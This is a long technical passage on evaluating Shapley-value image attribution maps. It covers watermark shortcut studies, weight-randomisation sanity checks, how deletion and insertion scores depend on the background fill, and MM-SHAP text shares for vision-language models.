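In the terms of section one, the clean networks show output reliance on the watermark without learned reliance. A map that highlights the watermark may therefore show output reliance accurately. Clark and colleagues are right that these maps don't reveal what a network has learned, which is the claim that matters most for shortcut hunting. But they go too far in calling the attributions "largely independent of the actual model", because the average ranged from 1.67 to 2.32 across the three settings even though the pictures were identical. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP also give zero to any pixel the network ignores, because the gradient there is zero, so they can credit a bright logo only if the network responds to it.

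The maps are harder to defend for the balanced networks. The watermark barely affects these networks' accuracy, but the maps give it two-thirds more attribution than an average pixel. One possible reason is suppression. To recognise an ear through a translucent logo, a network has to subtract the logo, so it uses the logo's pixels without treating them as evidence for either animal. Clark and colleagues discuss this and point out that correcting such a network would probably make it worse.

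RIW can't distinguish subtraction from a shortcut because it discards the signs. Suppose the logo covers just two pixels. In a shortcut network, both pixels push towards "dog" by 0.2. In a balanced network, one pushes towards "dog" by 0.2 and the other pushes away from it by 0.2. The absolute values add up to 0.4 in both networks, but the signed values add up to 0.4 in the first and zero in the second. KernelSHAP gives a cell that covers the whole logo a single signed number, so it might distinguish the two networks.

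### Inverted colours and the lightness study

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 encodes white and 1 encodes black. The pictures look the same to a person, and the retrained networks are about as accurate as before. But in the Gradient SHAP maps, the watermarked area now gets less attribution when the watermark is present than when it is absent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to raw pixel values.

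A more specific explanation is that they had changed the background. Gradient SHAP compares each pixel with a background picture, and theirs was all zeros, which is black on the ordinary scale and white on the reversed one. For a linear classifier, a pixel's attribution is its weight multiplied by its difference from the background, w(x − b), as in section four. A pale logo is far from black and close to white, so it gets more attribution against the black background than against the white one. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, had already warned that a black background favours bright pixels.

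The lightness study changes the lightness of whole pictures instead of adding a logo. It uses 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation. In the shortcut version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. In a third version, they only normalised the lightness.

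The shortcut was stronger this time. Networks trained on it scored 0.968 on shortcut pictures but only 0.643 on balanced ones, while the other networks scored between 0.875 and 0.898 on every test set. Yet with four of the five methods, the share of attribution on the lightness channel depended mainly on the test picture. It was higher for lightened pictures and lower for darkened ones, whatever the network had learned.

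A zero reference predicts this too, since a lighter picture is further from zero in the lightness channel. Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, was the exception. In the balanced and normalised settings it showed no noticeable dependence on lightness, and in the shortcut setting it gave the channel slightly more attribution for both darkened and lightened pictures, as a method that tracks what the model learned should. But one variant of LRP followed lightness in this study and still highlighted the watermark when the colour scale was reversed, which a zero reference doesn't explain, so edges probably matter as well.

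### Gradient SHAP is not KernelSHAP

The study has "SHAP" in its list of methods, and it would be easy to cite it as a test of SHAP maps in general. Gradient SHAP works quite differently from KernelSHAP. As Captum, the library that Clark and colleagues used, describes it, the method picks a random point on the line between a background picture and the photograph, and calculates the gradient of the score there. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the photograph and the background, and averages the result over K such points:

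$$\phi_i\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_i-b_i^{(k)})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(b^{(k)}+\alpha_k\,(x-b^{(k)})\Bigr)$$

Here b is a background picture and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Captum uses only five points by default, and its documentation recommends more than one background picture. With a single black picture, as in this study, the method becomes a five-point estimate of integrated gradients, so the study tested the same idea twice. The averages for the two methods never differ by more than 0.06, so using so few points probably did little harm.

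According to SHAP's documentation, integrated gradients extend Shapley values to games with infinitely many players, and the results "are a bit different from SHAP values". Suppose a picture has two pixels, both at full brightness (1), and the score is the first pixel's brightness multiplied by the square of the second's. The score is zero if either pixel is black, so on a black background their Shapley values are 1/2 each. Gradient SHAP brightens both pixels together. Along that path the score is twice as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first, so the second gets 2/3 and the first gets 1/3.

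The two methods run the network on different kinds of unnatural picture. Gradient SHAP uses dimmed copies of the whole photograph that keep every edge, while KernelSHAP uses photographs with some cells painted over. Gradient SHAP also scores each of the 49,152 inputs (128 × 128 pixels in three colours) separately, whereas KernelSHAP gives one score to each cell.

Two of the study's findings should carry over to KernelSHAP. A cell's share will depend on how far its colour is from the paint, and a network that reacts to an unfamiliar logo will produce a map that highlights it. The near-tie between the shortcut and balanced networks is less certain to carry over, because it may depend on the missing signs. With KernelSHAP, painting over the logo also covers the scenery beneath it, so a balanced network could be unaffected by the logo but still react to the black square.

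### Randomising the weights

An older test goes further than changing the training data and destroys what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them. If a method's maps stay the same after either change, the method can't help debug a network.

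Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients fell in between. Its map of an ImageNet photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The pixel rankings stayed similar when they were based on absolute values, but when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

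The cat-and-dog study used absolute values, so it measured the version of these maps that is least sensitive to the network. Adebayo and colleagues also note that integrated gradients and one variant of LRP approximate the input multiplied by the gradient. Three of the five methods in the later study are therefore closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

They explain the surviving bird by replacing the gradient with random numbers and showing that its product with the input still looks like the input. In a linear network with random weights and a black background, a pixel's absolute attribution is on average proportional to its brightness, so RIW should be 1.40, the same as for the pixel values themselves. The clean networks' 2.32 is well above that, which is further evidence that these maps contain more than a copy of the picture.

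One weakness of the check is that pure noise passes it. A KernelSHAP map made with far too few runs changes completely when the network's weights change, but it also changes completely when only the random seed changes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights, including a SHAP variant based on DeepLIFT, but suggested that noisier gradients in the random networks might be one reason. Passing the check is necessary for a faithful map but far from sufficient. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) compares it with a different kind of test, which blurs the 30 regions that a map ranks highest.

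### A dead salmon and the right comparison

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond, because standard analyses of the time made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same kind of problem. In its demonstration, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a completely random language model could partly predict whether film reviews were positive.

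A statistical correction would have removed the false result in the salmon study. The paper considers a harder case, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a network that never learned the task. It recommends testing each explanation against an explicit alternative, such as a network with random weights, one trained on shuffled labels, or one that is only partly trained. It also recommends that researchers state what quantity they are estimating and how uncertain the estimate is.

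The watermark result fits this description well. An RIW of 1.83 is large compared with 1, the value for an average pixel, but not compared with 1.67 or 2.32. A researcher with only the shortcut networks would have reported a success. The paper also lists a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed as a separate kind of error, and inferring learned reliance from output reliance is an example.

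The right network to compare against depends on the claim. A network with random weights needs no training, but it differs from a trained one in almost every respect, so doing better than it shows only that training mattered somehow. To test whether a network learned a watermark shortcut, it is better to compare it with a network of the same architecture, trained on the same photographs but with a watermark that doesn't predict the class.

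A map of a random network isn't necessarily wrong either, because the network is still a function of its input, and exact Shapley values correctly divide up its output. But a similar map of a trained network shouldn't be treated as evidence of training.

### The missing experiment for KernelSHAP

None of these studies compares how much KernelSHAP image maps vary between networks with how much they vary between explainer settings. The closest work uses tabular data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five different random seeds while keeping the explainer fixed. They then kept the model fixed and ran KernelSHAP with five random samples of 100 background rows.

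Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, but rerunning the explainer changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. In one of the large datasets, on credit risk, two explanations for the same neural network and the same person disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. That dataset has only ten features, so the budget of 1,024 runs covered every coalition, and the disagreement must have come from the background rows.

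Hwang and colleagues also found that stability can be misleading. When they summarised the background data in a few clusters, repeated runs agreed much better, but many of the rankings differed from those based on the full data. They varied the two sources of randomness one at a time, so their results can't show how the two interact.

An image version could reuse the cat-and-dog networks, with 25 in each of four groups (shortcut, balanced, clean and random). KernelSHAP would explain each network's "dog" logit for the same 100 photographs, with and without the watermark. The explainer settings would be two grids (4 by 4 and 8 by 8), three backgrounds (black, white and blurred) and five random seeds. The outcome would be the signed sum of the shares in the cells that the watermark touches, minus the same sum for the photograph without the watermark. Random networks can have outputs on a very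 different scale, so the analyst should first divide each map's shares by the sum of their absolute values.

This outcome, y, then splits into parts:

$$y=\mu+T+N+E+(T\times E)+\text{rest}$$

T is the effect of the training set, N is the difference between networks with the same training, E is the effect of the explainer's grid and background settings, and T × E is how much the effect of training depends on those settings. The rest includes differences between photographs and the noise between seeds. If KernelSHAP maps show what a network has learned to rely on, T should be large compared with N and the seed noise.

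A large E would matter less than it might seem. Here are two invented sets of results, each with two kinds of network and two backgrounds:

| Network | First case, black | First case, white | Second case, black | Second case, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Balanced | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The background explains 80% of the variation in both cases. In the first, the shortcut network is 0.10 higher with either paint, so an analyst who uses the same paint for both maps will reach the right conclusion. In the second, the shortcut network is higher with black paint but the balanced network is higher with white, so the conclusion depends on the paint. The remaining 20% is all T in the first case and all T × E in the second, a difference that a study would miss if it reported only the background's effect.

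The same data could test output reliance. The experimenters add the watermark themselves, so they have the original photograph and can measure how much the watermark changes the logit. If KernelSHAP tracks output reliance, it should give the watermark a larger share in networks where the logit changes more, and in the same direction as that change. This should hold for the clean networks too. The maps could pass this test and still fail to separate the shortcut networks from the rest.

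With the SHAP library's default budgets, the design requires 600,000 maps and about 1.3 billion runs of the network. A network this small would take about a day and a half to complete them at 10,000 pictures a second.

An auditor with a single network could use a smaller version. She would train 20 networks on balanced data, make their maps with the same settings, and check whether the audited network's share on the watermark exceeds all of theirs. If it were just another balanced network, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding them all, just under 5%. But she would already have to suspect the watermark to build the balanced data.

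## Scoring the maps: why deletion and insertion tests do not settle the matter

Most comparisons of attribution methods use deletion and insertion scores, which need a network, a photograph and a map, but no planted cues or retraining. If the map ranks the cells well, hiding the top-ranked cells first should make the network's output fall quickly, and revealing them first should make it rise quickly.

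### Two curves for the cat picture

To get a deletion score, the analyst hides the cells one by one, from highest share to lowest. She runs the classifier at each step and averages the outputs. This average is the area under the curve, and lower is better. To get an insertion score, she starts with every cell hidden, reveals them in the same order and averages the outputs again, but this time higher is better.

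In the cat picture from section one, the Shapley values put the head first, then the body, then the lawn. This table compares that order with two others:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, lawn | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.600 |
| Body, head, lawn | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.525 |
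| Lawn, body, head | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.325 |

The Shapley order beats all five alternatives on both tests. A random order averages 0.45 on each.

The scores depend only on the order of the cells, so a map that gave the head 0.79 and the body 0.01 would score the same. They also cover very little of the game. With 49 cells, each curve passes through 50 of the 560 trillion coalitions.

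A deletion score means little unless it is compared with scores for other maps of the same network and the same pictures. Two of the two-cell classifiers in section five have identical Shapley maps, although one needs only one of the cells and the other needs both. The deletion score is 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Ranking the cells differently would not change either score, because the cells are interchangeable.

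### Fitted and graded on the same kind of picture

KernelSHAP fits its shares to the network's outputs on pictures with hidden cells, and a deletion test checks the ranking against the network's outputs on more pictures of that kind. If both fill the hidden cells with the same background, they measure the network's response to the same kind of change. In the cat example, every picture on the two curves is one of the eight that KernelSHAP used.

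With 49 cells, most of the test pictures would be new to KernelSHAP. The test can therefore still detect a map made with too few runs, but it can't detect a bad background. If black squares in certain places make the photograph look like a crossword puzzle, KernelSHAP gives those cells high shares, and the map gets a good score because the deletion test blacks them out first.

Section four described, for two fills, how a map scores better when the test uses the same fill as the map. This advantage is fairly general. Blücher and colleagues made Shapley maps with four fills and tested each map with all four, using two scores. The map whose fill matched the test came first in six of the eight comparisons and was less than 0.002 behind the winner in the other two. A mismatch worsened the score by at most 0.072, on a scale where the best map in their main comparison scored 0.47.

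Matching cells can give a similar advantage. In the MorphoSHAP comparison from section three, each method's test hid or restored that method's own regions.

### Eleven backgrounds, many rankings

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, changed the background in the test but kept the maps the same. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50. Their 11 backgrounds included solid colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies.

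The deletion ranking of the methods changed so much between backgrounds that a researcher could pick a background to favour a particular method. Insertion rankings were much more stable. With a vision transformer and nine backgrounds, deletion rankings were just as unreliable, and insertion rankings were less stable than with the ResNet.

A linear model is enough to produce the problem. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of pixel brightness, with weights w, and hidden pixels turn black. Hiding a pixel lowers every later point on the deletion curve by its weight times its brightness. If u₁ is the first pixel to go, u₂ the second and so on, the sum of the d outputs after each step is

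$$\text{constant}-\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}$$

This sum is smallest when the pixels with the largest wx come first. Picard and colleagues show that four methods produce that order: the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, hiding one pixel at a time, and RISE, which averages the network's output over random masks that leave a pixel visible.

They then add noise between 0 and 1 instead of painting pixels black, and conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by w alone, become the best methods. The sign in this result seems wrong. The noise brightens pixels on average, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from changing the pixels with the most negative weights first, the reverse of the gradient's order. The result would be correct if the noise darkened the pixels. With either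 kind of noise, the best order no longer depends on brightness, so the main argument still holds.

Two ordinary paints can also reverse a ranking. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 2 and a brightness of 0.6, and pixel B has a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9:

| Background in the test | First pixel | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | A | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Black | B | 1.10 | 1.00 |
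| White | A | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| White | B | 2.43 | 2.67 |

Both tests favour the map that ranks A first when the background is black, and the map that ranks B first when it is white. By the formula from section four, KernelSHAP's shares are 1.2 for A and 0.9 for B on black, and −0.8 and −0.1 on white. Each KernelSHAP map therefore beats the other when the tests use its own background. For any linear model, no ranking can beat exact KernelSHAP in a test that uses the same background as the map.

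### Why insertion looks stable

Picard and colleagues argue that the stability of insertion comes from a flaw, which would make it a poor reason to prefer the test. They measured how far each partly hidden picture was from the nearest training picture, using the network's internal features. By this measure, out-of-distribution pictures contributed about 80% of the insertion score but only about 20% of the deletion score.

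An insertion test starts with a picture that contains only background. The best-scoring maps make the picture resemble the network's training images in the fewest steps, and these tend to be the same maps whatever the background is. Rankings from different backgrounds then agree because they all measure how the network's output changes as the picture becomes more like its training images.

This explanation is plausible, though the experiments don't isolate it. Some of the contrast follows from the shape of the curves. A good map makes the deletion curve drop early, so most of the area comes from the first few steps, when the picture is nearly whole. The same map makes the insertion curve rise early, so much of its area comes from pictures that are still mostly hidden. A high insertion score therefore requires the network to recognise the object in such pictures.

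The ResNet confidently assigned most of the background-only pictures to some class, so an insertion curve can start with evidence for a class other than the one being explained.

### Removing information or staying realistic

Picard and colleagues want a background to remove information while keeping the picture close to the network's training data. They measured information removal by how far the logits fell as the background covered more of the picture, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training picture. Among the standard backgrounds, those that removed more information also produced pictures farther from the training data.

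Realistic inpainting doesn't solve this problem. They give the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A good map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes it, and the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The output hardly changes, so the correct map gets a bad score. In another of their examples, the test removed scattered pixels for one map and structured regions for another. The inpainting model reconstructed much the same picture from both, and the two maps got identical deletion scores.

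They propose building a background for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the network's last layer receives an input of almost zero, while keeping the image's frequencies similar to those of ordinary photographs. This background balanced the two properties better than the standard ones did.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because an input of zero to the last layer nearly fixes both measurements in advance. The logits become constants, and the distance to the nearest training picture can't be much larger than the size of the smallest training features. Even if the whole image is neutral, a patch of it next to half a dog may not be. Each network also gets a different background, which makes scores even harder to compare across networks.

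### Subtracting one score from the other

Blücher and colleagues had proposed a simpler remedy, which keeps the ordinary backgrounds and combines the two scores. They built 40 tests from five fills, four cell counts and two ResNet-50s, and used each test to rank several methods based on gradients or LRP, along with a random order. Across the 40 tests, deletion gave 17 different rankings and insertion gave 23. When patches from training photographs filled the holes, integrated gradients beat plain gradients and LRP on deletion but lost to both on insertion. When a diffusion model filled them, integrated gradients lost to both on deletion but beat both on insertion.

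Much of this disagreement comes from how quickly a background destroys the picture. A harsh one lowers the output early, which leaves little room for a good map to improve the deletion score and plenty of room to improve the insertion score. A gentle one does the opposite. If R is the average score of a random order, a map's improvements on the two tests add up to

$$(\text{insertion}-R)+(R-\text{deletion})=\text{insertion}-\text{deletion}$$

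R cancels out of the combined score. In the cat picture, the Shapley order scores 0.600 − 0.325 = 0.275, and a random order scores zero on average. Across the 40 tests, the combined score produced only seven different rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score was 0.011 for deletion and 0.013 for insertion, but only 0.0005 for the combined score.

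Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with 12 methods and 10 backgrounds and found it as unstable as the other two. They suggest that the score looked stable in the earlier study because the backgrounds used there removed too little information. The number of methods may also matter, because six methods can be ranked in 720 orders and 12 in 479 million, so some reshuffling is much more likely with 12.

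In the two-pixel example, the map that ranks A first gets a combined score of +0.10 on black and −0.23 on white, so the combined score can't work in general. Subtraction removes the background's overall effect on recognition, but not how that effect varies between cells. The combined score is still a better summary than either score alone, as long as nobody treats it as independent of the background.

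The choice of test also affects how Shapley values compare with methods that need less computation. In section four, Shapley maps had a clear lead in a test with simple inpainting. But Blücher and colleagues also ran a deletion test in which a diffusion model filled the holes, and none of the Shapley maps had been computed with that fill. The best Shapley map then improved on a random order by 0.22 and the worst by 0.20, while LRP, which needs only one backward pass through the network, improved on it by 0.21.

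### KernelSHAP against a random map

In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) compared KernelSHAP with a dozen other methods that hide parts of the picture, including their own, WaFR, which searches large images by dividing the regions that matter into smaller ones. KernelSHAP used 50 superpixels. The deletion and insertion scores below come from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the localisation score, the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of a map's positive attribution fell in the correct quarter.

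| Map | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.250 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.507 | 0.250 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.718 | 0.111 | 0.635 | 0.627 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.117 | 0.557 | 0.846 |
| SHAP's partition explainer | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.051 | 0.659 | 0.748 |
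| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.640 | 0.905 |

KernelSHAP came second to WaFR on localisation. On deletion, it scored barely better than random numbers for ResNet-50 and worse than them for VGG16. It's hard to believe that a map which finds the right quarter so reliably is less informative about VGG16 than random numbers.

The shape of the holes probably explains much of this. Each step of the test removes 502 pixels. With a random map, these pixels are scattered across the photograph, while with a KernelSHAP map they form a single patch about half the size of a superpixel. Scattered holes can disrupt a network without removing any particular object. Danese and colleagues themselves warn that deletion can reflect the shape of the removed region instead of its content.

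Insertion scores have a different weakness, because a map can score fairly well without any information from the network. For ResNet-50, a blob in the centre of the image scores about three-quarters of the way from the random map to KernelSHAP, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

The choice of fill also affected conclusions about the design of WaFR. On photographs of manufacturing defects, removing one component of the method improved the deletion score by 0.033 when the researchers filled the holes with grey. It worsened the score by 0.016 when they used ROAD, which fills the holes from neighbouring pixels and adds some noise.

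KernelSHAP did worse on very large images. On microscope slides of lymph nodes, Danese and colleagues measured how often a map ranked a patch of tumour above a nearby patch without tumour. KernelSHAP scored 0.778 and WaFR 0.949, where guessing gives 0.5. In artificial scenes 8,192 pixels wide, KernelSHAP's top-ranked pixel almost never landed on the target. With 50 superpixels, each one covers about 1.3 million pixels, and even the largest target covered only 66,000, so the top-ranked pixel could have missed the target nearly every time even if KernelSHAP always chose the right superpixel.

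### Big cells and the pointing game

Large superpixels can also make a map look better than it is. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. Every pixel in a superpixel has the same value, so a KernelSHAP map has hundreds of pixels tied for first place. Some software counts a hit if any of these pixels lies on the object, so a uniform map would get a perfect score.

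*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured how much this rule matters, using 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. KernelSHAP had 80 superpixels and 2,208 runs, and its top-ranked region typically contained about 1,000 pixels. The researchers first applied the generous rule, then drew one of the tied pixels at random, and finally averaged every map over the same blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. These are the hit rates for a vision transformer:

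| Method | Any tied pixel | One tied pixel at random | Same blocks for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| AttnLRP | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.926 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |

The last two are variants of LRP, and AttnLRP is specific to transformers. KernelSHAP ranks first under the generous rule but behind both LRP variants under the other two rules. LIME falls even further. The results for ResNet-50 are similar, with KernelSHAP dropping from 0.965 to 0.825 when a single pixel has to fall on the object.

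The faster methods also better predicted the effect of hiding parts of a picture. In a deletion test that stopped after the first 20% of steps, where lower scores are better, AttnLRP scored 6.43 and KernelSHAP 7.50. AttnLRP took 0.10 seconds per picture and KernelSHAP 6.71. For ResNet-50, LRP-γ scored 4.53 and KernelSHAP 5.81, only slightly better than the plain gradient's 5.91.

These results concern KernelSHAP with a particular grid and a limited budget, so they don't show that exact Shapley values rank regions badly. The budget of about 28 runs per cell is more than the apple and strawberry tutorial uses, and the coarse cells may have worsened KernelSHAP's scores more than sampling noise did. KernelSHAP gives each superpixel a single value, which doesn't determine which part of it to hide first, while LRP gives every pixel its own value. But unlike KernelSHAP, LRP needs access to the network's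 internals.

Tuning a method for better localisation can also worsen its deletion score. *Playing the Network Backward* introduces a method with adjustable settings. Choosing the settings that performed best on localisation raised the maps' overlap with the outlined objects from 0.509 to 0.711 but worsened the deletion score from 6.97 to 7.48, which means the maps became somewhat worse at predicting what the network does.

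### What a good score can support

A good deletion score is evidence that the map's ranking predicts the effect of hiding parts of the image in one particular way. If a map scores better than other maps when the test blacks out squares, blacking out its top-ranked squares should lower the output faster than blacking out theirs, at least for similar photographs and the same network. This helps when choosing between two sampling budgets or checking whether a map is more than sampling noise. The score also measures a form of output reliance, as defined in section one.

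To make the test harder to pass by accident, the analyst should fill the hidden cells with at least one background that wasn't used to make the maps. She should divide the image into the same cells for every method, so that no map scores better because of the shape of the regions it hides, and include a random map and a central blob for comparison. If the KernelSHAP map scores best with black, grey and blurred cells, its ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of background.

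Even then, the score can't establish that a network learned to rely on a feature. On the clean networks from the cat-and-dog study, a map that ranked the watermark first could get an excellent deletion score, and an auditor who took that as proof of a learned shortcut would be wrong.

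## Grid maps as published evidence: vision-language models and a thermal-camera study

Researchers who publish Shapley maps often use them to support a claim about a whole model, for example that it answers questions about photographs while hardly using the photographs. Several of these studies are about vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input. Some of these models rate how well a caption fits an image, and others answer questions in words.

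### Turning an answer into a number

KernelSHAP explains a number, and a model that rates captions already outputs one. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) use that rating as the value function in *MM-SHAP*.

A model that writes answers generates them one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. The analyst can record the answer to the whole picture, then hide some cells and measure how probable that same answer is now. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models*, use the likelihood of the complete answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

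$$v(S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\,x_S,\,q)$$

Here a₁ to a_T are the answer's tokens, x_S is the partly hidden picture and q is the question. In a long answer, much of this product can depend on phrasing. If hiding a cell makes "in view" more probable than "visible", the cell gets credit even though the meaning is the same. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) instead calculate separate Shapley values for each token and average them.

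Some commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses only the text of their answers. PixelSHAP repeats the same question with parts of the picture hidden, and a second network converts each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. The value function is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new and original answers, which is 1 if the answers are identical.

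Without probabilities, the analyst can't see changes in confidence. Suppose a model is given the cat picture from section one and answers "yes" to "Is there a cat?" whenever its probability of a cat is at least 0.5. It then answers "yes" if the head is visible and "no" otherwise. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the head gets a share of 1 and the body gets 0, compared with 0.55 and 0.25 when the probabilities were used.

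The map also depends on which answers the second network scores as similar. "The bus is red" and "The bus is blue" may have similar embeddings, although the only word that matters has changed. If the model varies its wording at random, the similarity can also fall even when the hidden cells are irrelevant. An analyst can reduce both problems by asking for a one-word answer and repeating the question. With 20 repeats, the proportion of "yes" answers has a standard error of up to 0.11, but the map takes 20 times as many runs.

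These are the settings of the four methods:

| Method | Cells | Hidden cells | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | Mostly 16 patches, plus the words | Black patches, masked words | Match between picture and caption | Two per cell plus one |
| MM-SHAP for written answers | Mostly 36 patches, plus the words | Masked patches and words | Probability of each token | Two per cell plus one |
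| Patchwise method | 144 patches | Set to zero | Likelihood of the answer | 1,000 |
| PixelSHAP | Detected objects | Covered, colour not stated | Similarity between answers | Slightly more than the number of objects |

### How much is owed to the text

MM-SHAP is meant to detect models that ignore one of their inputs. For example, a model can answer many "How many…?" questions correctly by always saying "two", without using the picture. To detect this, earlier researchers removed or swapped the picture and measured the loss of accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this test fails when the model's original answer was wrong. It also fails when the right answer is that the caption doesn't match the picture, because that answer is still right without the picture.

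Their alternative gives every patch and every word a Shapley value φ, and calculates the text's share of the total:

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{\text{words}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{words}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{\text{patches}}|\phi_j|}$$

They tested three kinds of model on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs each picture with its caption and with a version of the caption in which one phrase is wrong. The average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. They conclude that models differ in which input they favour. Two earlier studies had each suggested that models all favour the same input, which was text in one study and images in the other.

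The text share depends partly on how many patches the picture is divided into. Suppose the rating is 1 if the word "strawberry" and the whole strawberry are visible, and 0 otherwise. If the strawberry fits in one patch, the word and the patch get half each, so the text share is 50%. If it covers four patches, the word and the patches get 1/5 each, so the text share falls to 20% even though the model and the caption are the same.

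Parcalabescu and Frank try to balance the two inputs by using more and smaller patches for longer captions. Under this rule, a longer caption can raise the image's share even if the model ignores the extra words. Most of their pictures have 16 patches, which limits the problem within their data. It is unclear how much the published shares would change with 9 or 64 patches. *CV-Probes* (2024), which uses MM-SHAP to study how much models rely on verbs, defines the image cells as superpixels or patches. That choice could also affect the share.

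In the strawberry example, the credit belongs to the combination of word and picture. *MultiSHAP* (2025) gives a value to each patch-word pair, as FIxLIP does for captions. It covers only pairs, and the number of runs grows with the number of patches times the number of words.

Sampling noise also affects the share. A typical caption and picture have about 40 cells between them, so MM-SHAP uses about 81 runs, or two per cell, compared with 20 per cell in the apple and strawberry tutorial. Averaging over a dataset doesn't remove this noise, though Parcalabescu and Frank argue that it does and that two runs per cell are therefore enough. Errors in signed values would average out, but MM-SHAP takes absolute values first, so every error counts as a contribution. Suppose 16 words each have a true value of 0.02, while 16 patches each have effects that cancel to zero. If every estimate has random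 error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the text share would be about 59% instead of 100%, however many pictures like this the analyst averages.

With equal numbers of words and patches, noise pulls the text share towards 50%, which Parcalabescu and Frank treat as balanced. They also take the stability of their scores as a good sign, but a score made mostly of noise would be stable too. In one counting test, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69% to 43% when the wrong captions contained the small numbers that models tend to prefer, but its text share only moved from 47% to 46%.

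The comparison between models is stronger evidence than the percentages. LXMERT and ALBEF were tested on the same captions and pictures, so noise and the number of patches alone can't easily explain the gap between them. But which model has the higher text share depends on the test. With ordinary photographs and matching captions, LXMERT's text share was 36%, and that of the ALBEF version trained to retrieve the same kind of photograph was 63%. With randomly chosen captions, LXMERT's share rose to 63% and ALBEF's fell to 54%. A more accurate conclusion is that LXMERT relies more on the image when the caption matches the picture.

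### Text shares of 96% and perfect accuracy

The 2025 study extends MM-SHAP to four models that write their answers, each with seven billion parameters. For each output token, it divides the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values, then averages these ratios over all the tokens and calculates the text share as before. Parcalabescu and Frank applied this to answers, to explanations that the models gave afterwards, and to reasoning that they wrote before answering. These are the text shares for 100 questions about photographs:

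| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Reasoning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

They conclude that the models are "heavily text-centric" and that images matter more for explanations than for answers.

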